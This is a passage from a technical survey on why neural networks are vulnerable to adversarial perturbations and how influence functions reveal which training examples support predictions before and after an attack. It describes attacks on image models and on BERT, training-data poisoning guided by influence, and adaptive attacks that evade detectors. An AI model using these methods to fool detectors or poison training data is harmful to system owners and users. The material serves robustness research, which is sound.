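This is again a sum of contributions from training examples, but it comes from the final weights and needs no record of training. Everything after $\lambda_iy_i$ is the first layer's part of the kernel. A training example can contribute at $x$ only through neurons that are active on both that example and $x$. An attacker near $x$ can therefore affect many contributions at once if the examples share neurons, but could affect only a few if each example had its own.

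### One perturbation for every training example

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that the second situation arises when the training examples are nearly perpendicular. They take $m$ examples of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions and let $p$ be the largest dot product, ignoring sign, between any two of them. The theorem needs

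$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

and at least a fraction $c$ of the examples in each class. For exactly perpendicular examples, this allows about a third as many examples as dimensions.

A robust network for such data is easy to build. Each example gets one neuron whose weight vector points along it, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off for every other example. Near any training example only one neuron is active, and changing the label takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$, the same order as the distance between examples.

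Training does not lead there. For every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, there is a single vector

$$z=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad \|z\|=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2m}}\right),$$

with a suitable positive $\eta$, that defeats the network on the whole training set. Subtracting $z$ flips every positive example, and adding it flips every negative one. The direction is the same as in the linear attack on perpendicular points, and the length shrinks at the same rate as the number of examples grows.

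A simple case used by Vardi and colleagues shows why small weights go with fragility. It has one example of length 100 along each of 10,000 axes, with half the examples positive and half negative. Network A has a neuron for each example with $w_j=2x_j/d$ and $b_j=-1$. Network B has $w_j=x_j/d$ and no bias. Both give every example a margin of exactly 1. Defeating A takes a perturbation of length about 50, but one of length 2.83 changes B's score on a positive example from 1 to −1 by adding a little of every negative example to the input. The input's own neuron still outputs 1, while the 5,000 negative neurons, which were at the threshold, now add −0.0004 each.

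Margin maximisation favours B because A's biases add so much to its sum of squared weights and biases. Even if we rescale the two layers of each network to make this sum as small as possible without changing the output, A's is still about 100 times B's. A neuron needs only small weights to respond strongly to its own example, since the example is 100 units long and the dot product grows with that length, but a bias is not multiplied by the input.

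The general proof has three steps. The first shows that every training example has a margin of exactly 1, so none of them drops out of the sum. The second shows that subtracting $z$ from a positive example lowers the input to every positive neuron. With output weights of $\pm1$, for simplicity, a positive neuron satisfies

$$w_j\cdot\sum_l y_lx_l\ \ge\ \sum_q\lambda_q\,\phi'_{qj}\,(d-mp),$$

and the limit on $m$ keeps $d-mp$ above zero. In words, the neuron is built from training examples with the same signs as in $z$, and the examples overlap too little for the cross terms to cancel this. The third step shows that the same change raises the input to every negative neuron. Part of the perturbation goes into bringing inactive neurons up to their thresholds, and the rest pulls the output down by at least 2. The negative neurons are strong enough to do this because they also have to give the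 negative training examples their margin of 1.

Because $z$ depends only on the training set, and not on the network's width or random starting weights, the same perturbation works on any two-layer network that training on that set might converge to. This is an idealised version of what happens with real attacks, where some perturbations fool a model on many images and attacks often transfer between models.

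In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues gave random labels to random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, so a network could only memorise the labels. They trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. Even with $d^{1.5}$ examples, or about 31,600 in 1,000 dimensions, at least 92% ended up within 10% of the smallest margin. One perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped all of those. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. The fragility therefore persists with far more examples than the theorem allows, but both the theorem and the experiments concern training points, and random labels contain no pattern that could generalise to new points.

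### From single points to clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to test data by replacing the single points with clusters. The points in each cluster have one label and Gaussian scatter around a mean of length $\sqrt d$. Several clusters can share a label, just as close-ups of pandas and pictures of pandas in snow could form two clusters labeled "panda". The cluster means must be nearly perpendicular to one another.

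With $k$ clusters, about $k\ln^2 d$ training examples are enough to include some from every cluster. Any KKT network then classifies new examples correctly with high probability, however many neurons it has. But a perturbation of length at most of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$, where $c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters, changes the network's classification of nearly all new examples. This perturbation points along $\sum_j y^{(j)}\mu^{(j)}$, the signed sum of the cluster means. A network with one neuron per cluster would withstand any perturbation of length up to $\sqrt d/8$.

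The length of this attack does not depend on the number of training examples, so more photographs from the same clusters would not make the trained network safer. Adding more clusters would make it easier to attack.

Frei and colleagues also compare the network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight, both classify new examples correctly, but fooling the nearest-neighbour classifier takes a larger perturbation, of order $\sqrt d$. As with the narrow-kernel model of the perpendicular points, the difference comes from how each method combines the same training examples.

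### Feature averaging

These results describe the limit of infinite training, which real training approaches very slowly. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) conjectured that a network trained on clustered data takes a particularly simple form. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of this conjecture for ordinary gradient descent that stops after finitely many steps.

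The data model generates each example by picking one of $k$ clusters at random and adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 to every coordinate of its centre $\mu_j$. The centres all have length $\sqrt d$ and are exactly perpendicular to one another. The clusters in the set $J_+$ have the positive label and the rest, $J_-$, have the negative label, with roughly balanced numbers of each. The network has $m$ positive neurons with output weight $1/m$ and $m$ negative ones with output weight $-1/m$. Training changes only the first layer, which starts from tiny random values.

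After enough steps, the weights of every positive neuron are close to

$$\lambda\sum_{j\in J_+}\frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2},$$

and every negative neuron has the same form with $J_-$ in place of $J_+$. The common factor $\lambda$ grows roughly as the logarithm of training time. All the positive neurons are thus near copies of one another, each pointing at the average of the positive cluster centres. This is *feature averaging*. Up to scale, the whole network reduces to two neurons:

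$$f(x)=\phi\Big(\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)-\phi\Big(\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j\cdot x\Big).$$

The starting weights are so small that the first training step outweighs them, and after it every positive neuron is active on every positive training example. Each positive example then changes all the positive neurons in the same way, by an amount that depends on its loss. Examples with smaller margins have larger losses and so change the weights more, which keeps the margins nearly equal. Every cluster therefore adds about the same amount to every neuron of its class, so each neuron learns an average of the clusters instead of specialising in one.

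The attack on this network moves an input against its own class's centres and towards the other's. For a positive example it is

$$\rho=-a\Big(\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j-\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j\Big).$$

The arithmetic is the same as for the 100 perpendicular points, with clusters in place of points. Suppose there are ten clusters, five in each class, in 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10. There is no noise, and the network is scaled so that its score at the first cluster's centre is 1. With $a=0.1$, the first cluster's contribution falls to 0.9 and the other nine contribute −0.1 each, so the score falls to zero. The length of this change to the input is $\sqrt{d/k}$, or about 17.5.

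In the same noiseless case, a network that keeps the clusters separate, with one neuron for each centre and a threshold halfway to it, resists perturbations until they reach $\sqrt d/2$, about 27.7. Its advantage over the averaged network is modest with ten clusters, but with 100 clusters the averaged network fails at about 5.5, while the limit for the separate neurons is still 27.7. Li and colleagues prove that separate neurons of this kind resist perturbations up to $\sqrt d/3$ when the noise is included.

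In the averaged network, most of the attack's damage comes from clusters other than the input's own. If real networks average this way, a study that measured only the support lost from the most similar training images would miss most of the attack's effect.

### Labelling the clusters separately

Li and colleagues also consider training examples labeled by cluster as well as class. They train a network with $k$ outputs to predict the cluster, then recover the two-class answer by subtracting the total probability of the negative clusters from that of the positive ones. They prove that, with this training, the neurons for output $j$ converge to the direction of $\mu_j$ alone, and that the two-class answer stays correct under perturbations proportional to $\sqrt d$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

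With two labels, training on a panda close-up pushes the same neurons in the same direction as training on a panda in snow. If each cluster has its own label, training on one of these images instead lowers the score for the other's output.

Finer labels alone do not guarantee a robust network. Li and colleagues construct a network in which output $j$ has weights $\mu_j+\sum_l\mu_l$, where the sum runs over all the clusters in the same class as cluster $j$. This network predicts the cluster labels almost perfectly, yet a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ still defeats it. Gradient descent from small weights does not find this network. The same implicit bias produces a fragile network from two labels and a robust one from $k$ labels, so the bias is not harmful in itself.

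The proof guarantees resistance up to $\sqrt d/10$. Because of the factor of 1/10, this exceeds $\sqrt{d/k}$ only when there are more than 100 clusters. Whether the remedy helps with fewer clusters has to be tested experimentally.

Li and colleagues first trained a network of ten neurons on 1,000 synthetic examples, which had 3,072 dimensions and fell into ten clusters. After 100 steps of training with two labels, each neuron was about equally aligned with all five clusters of its class. When the network was trained with ten labels, each neuron mainly matched one cluster.

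They then turned CIFAR-10 into a two-class task by merging its first five classes into one and its last five into the other. They took a ResNet18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a two-layer network of 30 neurons, and trained only the last layers. They used the average internal representation of each original class in place of cluster centres. Two-class training again produced neurons that mixed the five original classes within a merged class, while ten-class training kept them apart. The results were the same with image representations from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions.

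To measure robustness, they trained ResNet18 models from scratch on either two-class or ten-class labels and tested both kinds on the two-class task. The two classes were the merged groups for CIFAR-10 and odd and even digits for MNIST. Under projected gradient descent attacks, the models trained on ten classes stayed more accurate than those trained on two as the perturbation budget grew, on both datasets and in both the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms.

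This intervention tests the hypothesis by changing how training combines the examples, and robustness changes in the predicted direction. The evidence has two weaknesses. First, ten-class labels carry more information than two-class labels and could improve a deep network in other ways. Second, the ten-class network is the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which Salvatore and colleagues found to score 0% under attack with a budget of 8/255, so keeping whole classes apart is evidently not enough. Splitting a natural class such as "cat" into its own modes would be a closer test, but nobody did this in these experiments.

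### How idealised the proofs are

The theorems on feature averaging require the number of dimensions $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. With ten clusters and a constant of one, that would be ten billion dimensions. The conditions of Frei and colleagues do not hold at 3,072 dimensions if the scatter has a variance of 1 in each coordinate, even when the cluster means are perpendicular. But the synthetic experiment showed averaging at that size, so these conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the effect.

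Li and colleagues varied the other assumptions one at a time. Averaging persisted with 10,000 and 50,000 training examples, with centres slightly off perpendicular (a cosine of up to 0.009), with centre lengths from 0.6 to 1.4 times the standard, and with half or double the ratio of signal to noise. They also tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and starting weights from 0.00001 to 0.001, and concluded that averaging needs both to be small. Ordinary training often uses larger learning rates and starting weights, so averaging this clean may be less common in practice than in the theory.

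A more serious gap is that the explanation does not cover the earlier layers of a deep network. Photographs, treated as lists of pixels, are not close to perpendicular, since most of them share broad patterns of light and dark. Li and colleagues found roughly perpendicular clusters only after a trained network had processed the images. Averaging in the last layers could explain why certain changes to the network's internal representation cause errors, but not why an invisible change to the pixels can produce those changes, because that depends on all the earlier layers. Li and colleagues conjecture that the earlier layers combine features in more complicated ways, which they connect with superposition, where one neuron represents several unrelated features.

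The effect also depends on the shape of the activation function. Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version and found that neurons then tend to learn the centre of a single subclass. The resulting network generalises well and resists any attack up to a constant radius, and training it requires no subclass labels. A likely reason is that a polynomial's slope rises with its input. If a neuron is slightly more aligned with one subclass, examples from that subclass change its weights more, which aligns it further until it specialises. A ReLU has the same slope for all active examples, so early alignment gives no such advantage. Min and Vidal report that shallow networks with their activation were much more robust than ReLU networks on real datasets. It is not yet known whether the same change would help a deep network.

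### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training addresses this problem by changing the examples used to update the model's weights. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analysed this method in a setting where each image is a set of patches. A few patches contain a strong sign of the class, such as a cat's ear, which they call a robust feature. Many others contain a weak sign, such as a faint texture, which they call a non-robust feature. The attacker can change the image enough to replace a weak sign with that of another class, but not enough to erase a strong one.

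The network is a two-layer convolutional one, meaning that it applies the same neurons to every patch. Its activation function is cubic for small inputs and linear for larger ones. During training, the weights of a neuron for class $i$ take the approximate form

$$w_i\approx A\,u_i+B\,v_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the robust feature and $v_i$ the non-robust one. Early in training, $A$ grows at a rate proportional to $A^2\sum\alpha^3$ and $B$ at a rate proportional to $B^2\sum\beta^3$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of the two features in each patch and the sums run over patches.

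In Li and Li's simulation, each example has one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so $B$ grows faster than $A$, and the gap widens because each rate increases with the square of its own coefficient. Once $B$ is large enough to classify the training set, the loss derivative falls almost to zero and $A$ stops growing while it is still small. The network classifies clean examples well, but an attacker can defeat it by altering only the weak patches. The cause differs from feature averaging because here the network learns a weak but common feature faster than a strong but rare one. In both cases, the attacker overturns a prediction that depends on the sum of many small terms.

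Adversarial training starts in the same way. The weights are small at first, so the gradient attack on each training example is small too, and the network begins by learning the non-robust features. As $B$ grows, the attack grows too, until it erases the weak signs from the training examples and $B$ stops growing. The attacker's budget in the simulation is 1.2, which is enough to erase a weak patch but at most 60% of a strong one. The robust patches therefore keep increasing $A$, which eventually overtakes $B$. In the simulation, this happened at around epoch 150 of 1,000. Accuracy under attack was zero until then and rose afterwards.

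Li and Li also looked for the two kinds of feature in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. For each image, they made a new one that produced the same internal representation in an existing network. They counted the new image as showing non-robust features if that network had been trained ordinarily, and robust features if it had been trained adversarially. Ordinary training then mostly improved accuracy on the images showing non-robust features, while adversarial training limited that improvement and raised accuracy on the images showing robust ones. This agrees with the theory, but the result follows partly from the definition, since "robust features" here are whatever an adversarially trained network represents. The proof covers only two-layer networks and one-step attacks.

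Li, Pan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that adversarial training works against averaging. When they used it on their synthetic clusters with two-class labels, the neurons moved towards representing clusters separately, though less completely than with cluster labels. Robustness improved a great deal but stayed slightly below what training with cluster labels gave. The training budget that worked best was an $\ell_2$ length of 40, close to half the distance between two cluster centres (half is about 39).

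### Whole prototypes and shared features

In the networks discussed so far, a stored example's influence on the output grows roughly in proportion to its overlap with the input. Influence grows more steeply in dense Hopfield networks, a family of memory models that store patterns of +1s and −1s. A pattern that overlaps with the input by a fraction $q$ has influence proportional to $q^{p-1}$, so the closest matches dominate more as the whole number $p$ increases. Krotov and Hopfield found that classifiers of this type can store either fragments that many inputs share, called the feature regime, or whole, recognisable examples, called the prototype regime. Attacks succeed in the feature regime but fail in the prototype regime.

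*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2026) offers an explanation based on a solvable model. A "teacher" network generates noisy examples from one hidden pattern, and a "student" network stores the examples and tries to recover the pattern. In the phase that resembles the feature regime, no single example looks much like the pattern, but together the examples determine it. In the phase that resembles the prototype regime, every example is close to the pattern.

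The attacker starts from the correct pattern and replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its entries with those of one stored example. In the feature phase this weakens the pull towards the pattern, which is proportional to $\eta\alpha(1-\varepsilon)^{p-1}$, and creates a pull towards the example, proportional to $\varepsilon^{p-1}$. Here $\alpha$ is the scaled number of examples, and $\eta$ depends on how noisy they are. The student still recovers the pattern as long as

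$$\varepsilon<\frac{(\eta\alpha)^{1/(p-1)}}{(\eta\alpha)^{1/(p-1)}+1}.$$

With $p=4$ and $\eta\alpha=1$, the attacker has to replace half the entries. Replacing a third is enough if there are an eighth as many examples, and a tenth is enough if there are 1/729 as many. About half of the replaced entries match the original by chance, so the visible change is about half as large as these fractions suggest. Thériault's simulations with 1,024 entries and $p=4$ agreed well with the formula. Random changes of the same size are much less effective.

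In the prototype phase, the same attack does no harm. It can pull the student towards a stored example, but that example is nearly identical to the correct pattern, so the answer is still right.

More examples make Thériault's student more robust because they are all noisy versions of one pattern, so each new one adds support for the right answer. In the theorem of Vardi and colleagues, more examples make the network more fragile, because the nearly perpendicular points share nothing and each new one gives the attacker another direction to use. The cluster results fit between the two, since extra examples from old clusters leave the attack's length unchanged and new clusters shorten it. Combining many examples is therefore dangerous when they have little in common except their label.

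Thériault's model has only one pattern, so an attack has no second class to target. A successful attack instead makes the student return a stored example rather than the pattern. Thériault notes that a fuller account of misclassification would need at least two patterns. The comparison with Krotov and Hopfield's classifiers is also indirect, because the examples stored in the student correspond to a classifier's learned weights rather than its training images.

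## Which training examples support a prediction before and after an attack

The theorems on feature averaging concern small networks and idealised data. For a full-sized classifier, researchers can estimate which training examples a prediction depends on, and compare the estimates for an input before and after an attack. The usual tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, by Koh and Liang, applied it to modern neural networks.

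### The three factors in the formula

Giving a training example $x_i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ moves the model's weights by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_i,y_i)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, from the influence formula. Multiplying this shift by the gradient at a test input $x$ gives the change in the loss there, which leads back to that formula:

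$$I(x_i,x)=-\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x,y)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_i,y_i).$$

If $I(x_i,x)$ is negative, extra weight on $x_i$ lowers the loss at $x$, so $x_i$ helps the model give $x$ the label $y$. Removing $x_i$ from a training set of $n$ examples corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$, which should change the loss at $x$ by about $-I(x_i,x)/n$.

The last factor, the training gradient, measures how strongly $x_i$ still affects the weights at the end of training. An example that the model fits confidently has a gradient near zero, so its influence is small even if it contributed a lot earlier in training. Examples with a high loss, such as ambiguous images, can have a large influence.

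The first factor, the test gradient, measures how the loss at $x$ depends on each weight. An attack on $x$ can change only this factor, because the other two depend only on the trained model and its training set. Any change in influence therefore comes from how the network processes the altered input, or from a change in the label $y$ used in the formula.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain the weights. $H^{-1}$ shrinks the influence along directions where moving the weights would raise the loss on many of those examples, and magnifies it along directions where the training data hardly vary, since the examples constrain the weights little there.

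The inverse Hessian can also turn a helpful example into a harmful one. For example, if two pixels usually brighten together, $H$ might have 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 off it. A test image has pixel values (1, 0.2), and a training image with the same label has (0.2, 1). Their dot product is 0.4, which suggests that the training image helps the prediction. With $H^{-1}$ in between, the product is about −2.8, so the training image harms the prediction. The two images depart from the usual pattern in opposite ways, since the test image is unusually bright in the first pixel and the training image in the second.

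Koh and Liang found the same thing when they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left $H^{-1}$ out of the calculation, every training 7 appeared to help with a test 7, because pixel values are never negative. Including it showed that many training 7s were harmful. Training examples can therefore oppose a prediction of their own class even when nobody has attacked the input.

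### Influence on clean images

Koh and Liang also compared two image classifiers trained to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. One was a support vector machine that compares images pixel by pixel. When it classified a test image of a fish, nearby training images of fish mostly helped, nearby images of dogs mostly harmed, and distant images had almost no influence. The other was Inception v3, a deep network from Google, with only its top layer retrained. For this network, a training image's influence had much less to do with its pixel distance from the test image. Both fish and dogs could help or harm, and some of the training images that most helped the network recognise a clownfish were of dogs.

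Influence also guided their attack on training images. The gradient of the influence with respect to the pixels of a training image,

$$-\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x,y)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_i,y_i),$$

shows how to alter that image to raise the loss at the test image $x$. They took up to 100 small steps in that direction, retraining the top layer after each one. Changing one training image flipped the answer on 335 (57%) of the 591 test images they attacked. Changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one.

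These changes moved a training image by less than 1% of the typical distance to the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about the full distance when measured in the network's last internal layer. The attack pushed the image in a direction where the training data vary little and $H^{-1}$ therefore magnifies influence. But the network was easier to attack than one that retrains every layer, because its lower layers were frozen, and Koh and Liang expected the attack to be harder with more training data.

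Adversarial training seems to change which examples a network relies on. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) estimated the influence of the CIFAR-10 training images on each test image, for a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network relied more on training images that a person would see as similar to the test image. The comparison used clean test images, so it does not show how an attack changes this reliance.

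### Where the supporting examples lie

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, compared clean and attacked images. They trained a ResNet-34 image classifier on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For each input, they computed how much each training image influenced the network's prediction and picked the most helpful and most harmful ones, between 30 and 500 of each depending on the dataset and the attack. To save time on the large test sets, they searched a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images.

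They then found each image's rank among the input's nearest neighbours by comparing activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes from an image. If the most helpful training image was the third closest to the input, its rank was 3. They trained a logistic regression on the ranks and distances of all the selected images to tell attacked inputs from clean ones.

For a clean image, the most helpful training images were mostly among its nearest neighbours. This was much less true for an attacked image. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an attack succeeds by moving the input to a part of the activation space where harmful training data can mislead the network. A simpler possible explanation is that the detector selects the training images most helpful for the label the network predicts, which is wrong after an attack. A small perturbation may move the input only just across the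 decision boundary, leaving it far from training images that clearly belong to the wrong class.

The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 99.96% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| JSMA (large changes to a few pixels) | 99.50% | 97.50% | 99.76% |
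| DeepFool (steps to the nearest boundary) | 99.32% | 77.17% | 99.06% |
| Carlini–Wagner (searches for a short $\ell_2$ change) | 99.5% | 96.51% | 99.59% |
| Projected gradient descent | 98.31% | 96.60% | 96.18% |
| EAD (Carlini–Wagner with a penalty on total pixel change) | 95.09% | 74.86% | 97.40% |

In most of these cases, the detector outperformed three others that used only distances or neighbours. But part of what it learned was specific to the attack it was trained on. When trained only on fast gradient sign examples, a detector that used every layer scored 84.4% against Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.5% when trained on Carlini–Wagner itself. A version that used only the last internal layer still scored 99.0% after training only on fast gradient sign examples.

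Cohen and colleagues also tested each kind of measurement separately, using DeepFool on CIFAR-10. The distance to the most helpful images alone gave an AUC of 99.8%. The distance to the most harmful images gave 82.1%, and their ranks gave only 66.1%. The most harmful images always came from a different class than the clean input, and mostly from a different class than the one predicted after the attack, so they ranked as distant neighbours in both cases. The detector's success therefore provides much more evidence about helpful images than about harmful ones.

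The experiment also lacked useful controls. Cohen and colleagues discarded clean images that the network misclassified and did not train the detector on images with random noise. A clean image near a decision boundary might show the same mismatch, in which case the detector measures nearness to the boundary rather than the effect of an attack.

### Gradients that match no training example

Dhaliwal and Shintre's detector uses gradient similarity, their substitute for influence that takes less computation because it leaves out $H^{-1}$. Gradient similarity is the dot product of the training and test gradients. For a given training example, it depends on the length of the test gradient and the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

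For clean MNIST digits, the gradient usually pointed in almost the same direction as the gradient of at least one training example. Attacks weakened the best match for 93% to 98% of the digits, depending on the attack. They also weakened it for 64% to 87% of images in a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and for every input tested from DREBIN, a set of Android apps labelled as malicious or harmless.

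The length of the gradient was a less reliable sign of an attack. Attacks usually made the gradient longer, because most stop near the decision boundary, where a small change in the weights has a large effect on the loss. But an iterative attack that continued after the label flipped pushed images deeper into the wrong class. On the two-class CIFAR task, only 2% of those images had a longer gradient than their clean originals, though the best cosine still fell for 64% of them.

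A logistic regression on the cosines detected six attacks with AUCs of 99% to 100%. When Dhaliwal and Shintre left one attack out of the detector's training, it still classified 94% to 100% of inputs correctly in all but one case. The exception was the attack that keeps going, on MNIST, where it classified 78% correctly.

These results count against the idea that the network misclassifies an attacked image because it closely resembles one training example of the wrong class. If that were the reason, the attacked image's gradient should match that example's gradient about as well as a clean image's gradient matches that of its closest training example. The results are compatible with many examples each adding a little to the wrong answer, as with the 100 perpendicular points, but measuring only the best match cannot establish this.

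### The same test on text

Tonni and Dras (2023), in *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples*, applied Cohen and colleagues' method to the language model BERT. They trained BERT for two tasks: judging whether IMDB film reviews were positive or negative, and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MultiNLI). They used two attacks, one that made spelling errors and one that swapped words for synonyms. In one positive review, changing "visits" to "trips" and "appropriate" to "adequate" turned BERT's answer negative.

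They computed the influence of 6,000 randomly chosen training texts and kept the 500 most helpful and 500 most harmful. On a balanced set of original and attacked texts, the detector's accuracy on IMDB was 100% for the spelling attack and 90% for the synonym attack. On MultiNLI, it was about 75% and 74%. The detector beat the others in three of the four cases and came a close second in the fourth. The spelling attack could alter up to half the words in a text, so the changes were not always small.

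Tonni and Dras also measured how much an attack changes which training texts support a prediction. For each of 1,000 texts, they took the most influential training texts for the original and for the attacked version, placed them on a two-dimensional map, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They repeated this with nearest neighbours.

| Task and attack | Influential texts | Nearest neighbours |
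|---|---|---|
| IMDB, spelling | 69% | 56% |
| IMDB, synonyms | 78% | 56% |
| MultiNLI, spelling | 64% | 56% |
| MultiNLI, synonyms | 56% | 56% |

In three of the four cases, the influential texts before and after the attack were easier to separate than the neighbours were. This suggests that an attack can leave a text among much the same neighbours while changing which training texts matter to the prediction. The exception was synonym attacks on MultiNLI, where there was no difference. Detection on text also improved as more examples were selected, whereas for images a few dozen were sometimes enough. Text models may draw on more training examples for each prediction, with less support from each one, but Tonni and Dras do not explain the difference.

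### Attackers who know about the detector

High detection rates against standard attacks are weak evidence of security, because those attacks aren't designed to avoid detection. An adaptive attack is designed to fool both the classifier and the detector.

Cohen and colleagues tried one such attack, adding a penalty to the Carlini–Wagner attack for moving the image away from the training images that had most helped the original prediction. Detection accuracy fell from 92% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and from 95% to 75% on SVHN, where the attack also became less effective, fooling the classifier on 46% of images instead of 96%. On CIFAR-100, detection accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but it fell from 74% to 65% when the detector used only distances.

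They concluded that the detector is robust, but the attack was not well matched to it. Keeping the image close to the training images that support the right label makes the wrong label harder to reach. The detector checks the image's distance to the supporters of the wrong label, so a better attack would pull the image towards training images of the wrong class.

Dhaliwal and Shintre tested their own detector more severely, with adaptive attacks. Each attack used a training example as a guide and changed the input so that its gradient became shorter and lined up with the guide's, while the model still misclassified it. The detector still had an AUC of 87% to 96% on MNIST, but its AUC fell to between 50% and 59% on the two-class CIFAR task, which is close to guessing.

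The successful CIFAR attacks show that an attacker can restore the match between an attacked image and the training examples while keeping the wrong label, so an image can be misclassified without a mismatch. However, these attacks had an average $\ell_2$ length of 4.5 to 5.6, about ten times the usual budget of 0.5, so they don't show that the detector fails against much smaller changes.

Tonni and Dras tested their detector on the two standard attacks, which were not designed to evade it, so its accuracy may also be lower against an informed attacker.

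### How well influence predicts retraining

A detector can work with inaccurate influence scores, provided they differ consistently between clean and attacked inputs. Explaining an error through training examples requires more accurate scores, because they have to predict how the model would behave if it were trained without those examples.

Koh and Liang checked their predicted changes in loss by removing training images one at a time and retraining. The predicted and actual changes matched closely for logistic regression on MNIST. For a convolutional network, their correlation was 0.86, but this network had only 2,616 weights, and retraining started from its trained weights instead of from scratch.

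Larger networks do worse. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the discrepancy into five parts, three of which account for most of it:

- Retraining normally starts from new random weights and may end at a different solution, while the formula describes a small move from the existing one.
- Researchers usually add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ to make it invertible, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving the weights.
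- Training often stops before the loss reaches its minimum. If a researcher removes an example and trains further, much of the change comes from the extra training.

The other two parts are the errors from treating the response to a removal as linear and from approximating $H^{-1}$. For most of the networks tested, both were at least ten times smaller.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give good estimates of how the existing model would change if it no longer had to fit one example but had to keep its other predictions much the same. These estimates are useful for finding mislabelled examples. They may also suit the study of attacks, since an attacker faces one finished model rather than the various models that other data might have produced. But they cannot be used to determine whether a network trained without certain examples would have resisted the attack.

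*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) finds that influence functions also become worse at predicting the effect of removing an example as training continues. This is because the weights of two training runs that differ in one example drift apart over time, even when every random choice is the same. Experiments with BERT and ResNet models confirmed this decline. However, a few extra training steps on influential examples corrected mistaken predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise treats influence as a useful first-order diagnostic that does not certify robustness.

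### Exact influence and certified rankings

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed much of the error by calculating influence through the whole training run. They give every training example a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and treat the final loss at a test input as a function $f(w)$ of these weights. The influence of example $i$ is the derivative $\partial f/\partial w_i$. To compute it, their method starts from the finished model and works backwards through training, adding up how a slightly larger $w_i$ at each step would have changed the final loss. This needs no Hessian and no assumption that training reached a minimum.

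They also hold the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so the answer concerns one particular model. When they removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and retrained a small ResNet, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Google's language model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods were no better than chance.

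The predictions get worse as the share of training examples removed grows towards 20%. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the example weights, and it often has to be modified to do so. Each test input needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one data-centre GPU for the CIFAR-10 network. Comparing 1,000 images before and after an attack would take about 500 GPU-hours. That is a lot of computation but possible, and the comparison would be much more reliable than one based on the approximations that Cohen and colleagues used.

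Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, addressed a different weakness, that small changes to the training data can reorder the list of most influential examples. They computed guaranteed ranges for attribution scores and checked which pairs of training examples the ranges could rank by influence. When they measured changes by ordinary Euclidean distance, they could not guarantee the ranking of any pair for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, because the inverse matrix in the score magnified small changes by a factor of over 10,000 and made the ranges useless. They then measured changes relative to how much the network's features normally vary in each direction, and could guarantee the ranking of 68.7% of the pairs.

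Part of the gain comes from this new definition of a small change, which counts movement along directions of low variation as large. Koh and Liang's attack on training images exploited such a direction. The guarantees cover changes to the training distribution with the test input held fixed, so a ranking may still change under an adversarial perturbation of that input.

### From a broken match to a cause

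The detection studies provide evidence that, under standard attacks, the training examples that support a prediction are often no longer the ones most similar to the input. The claim that opposing examples *cause* the error goes beyond this evidence.

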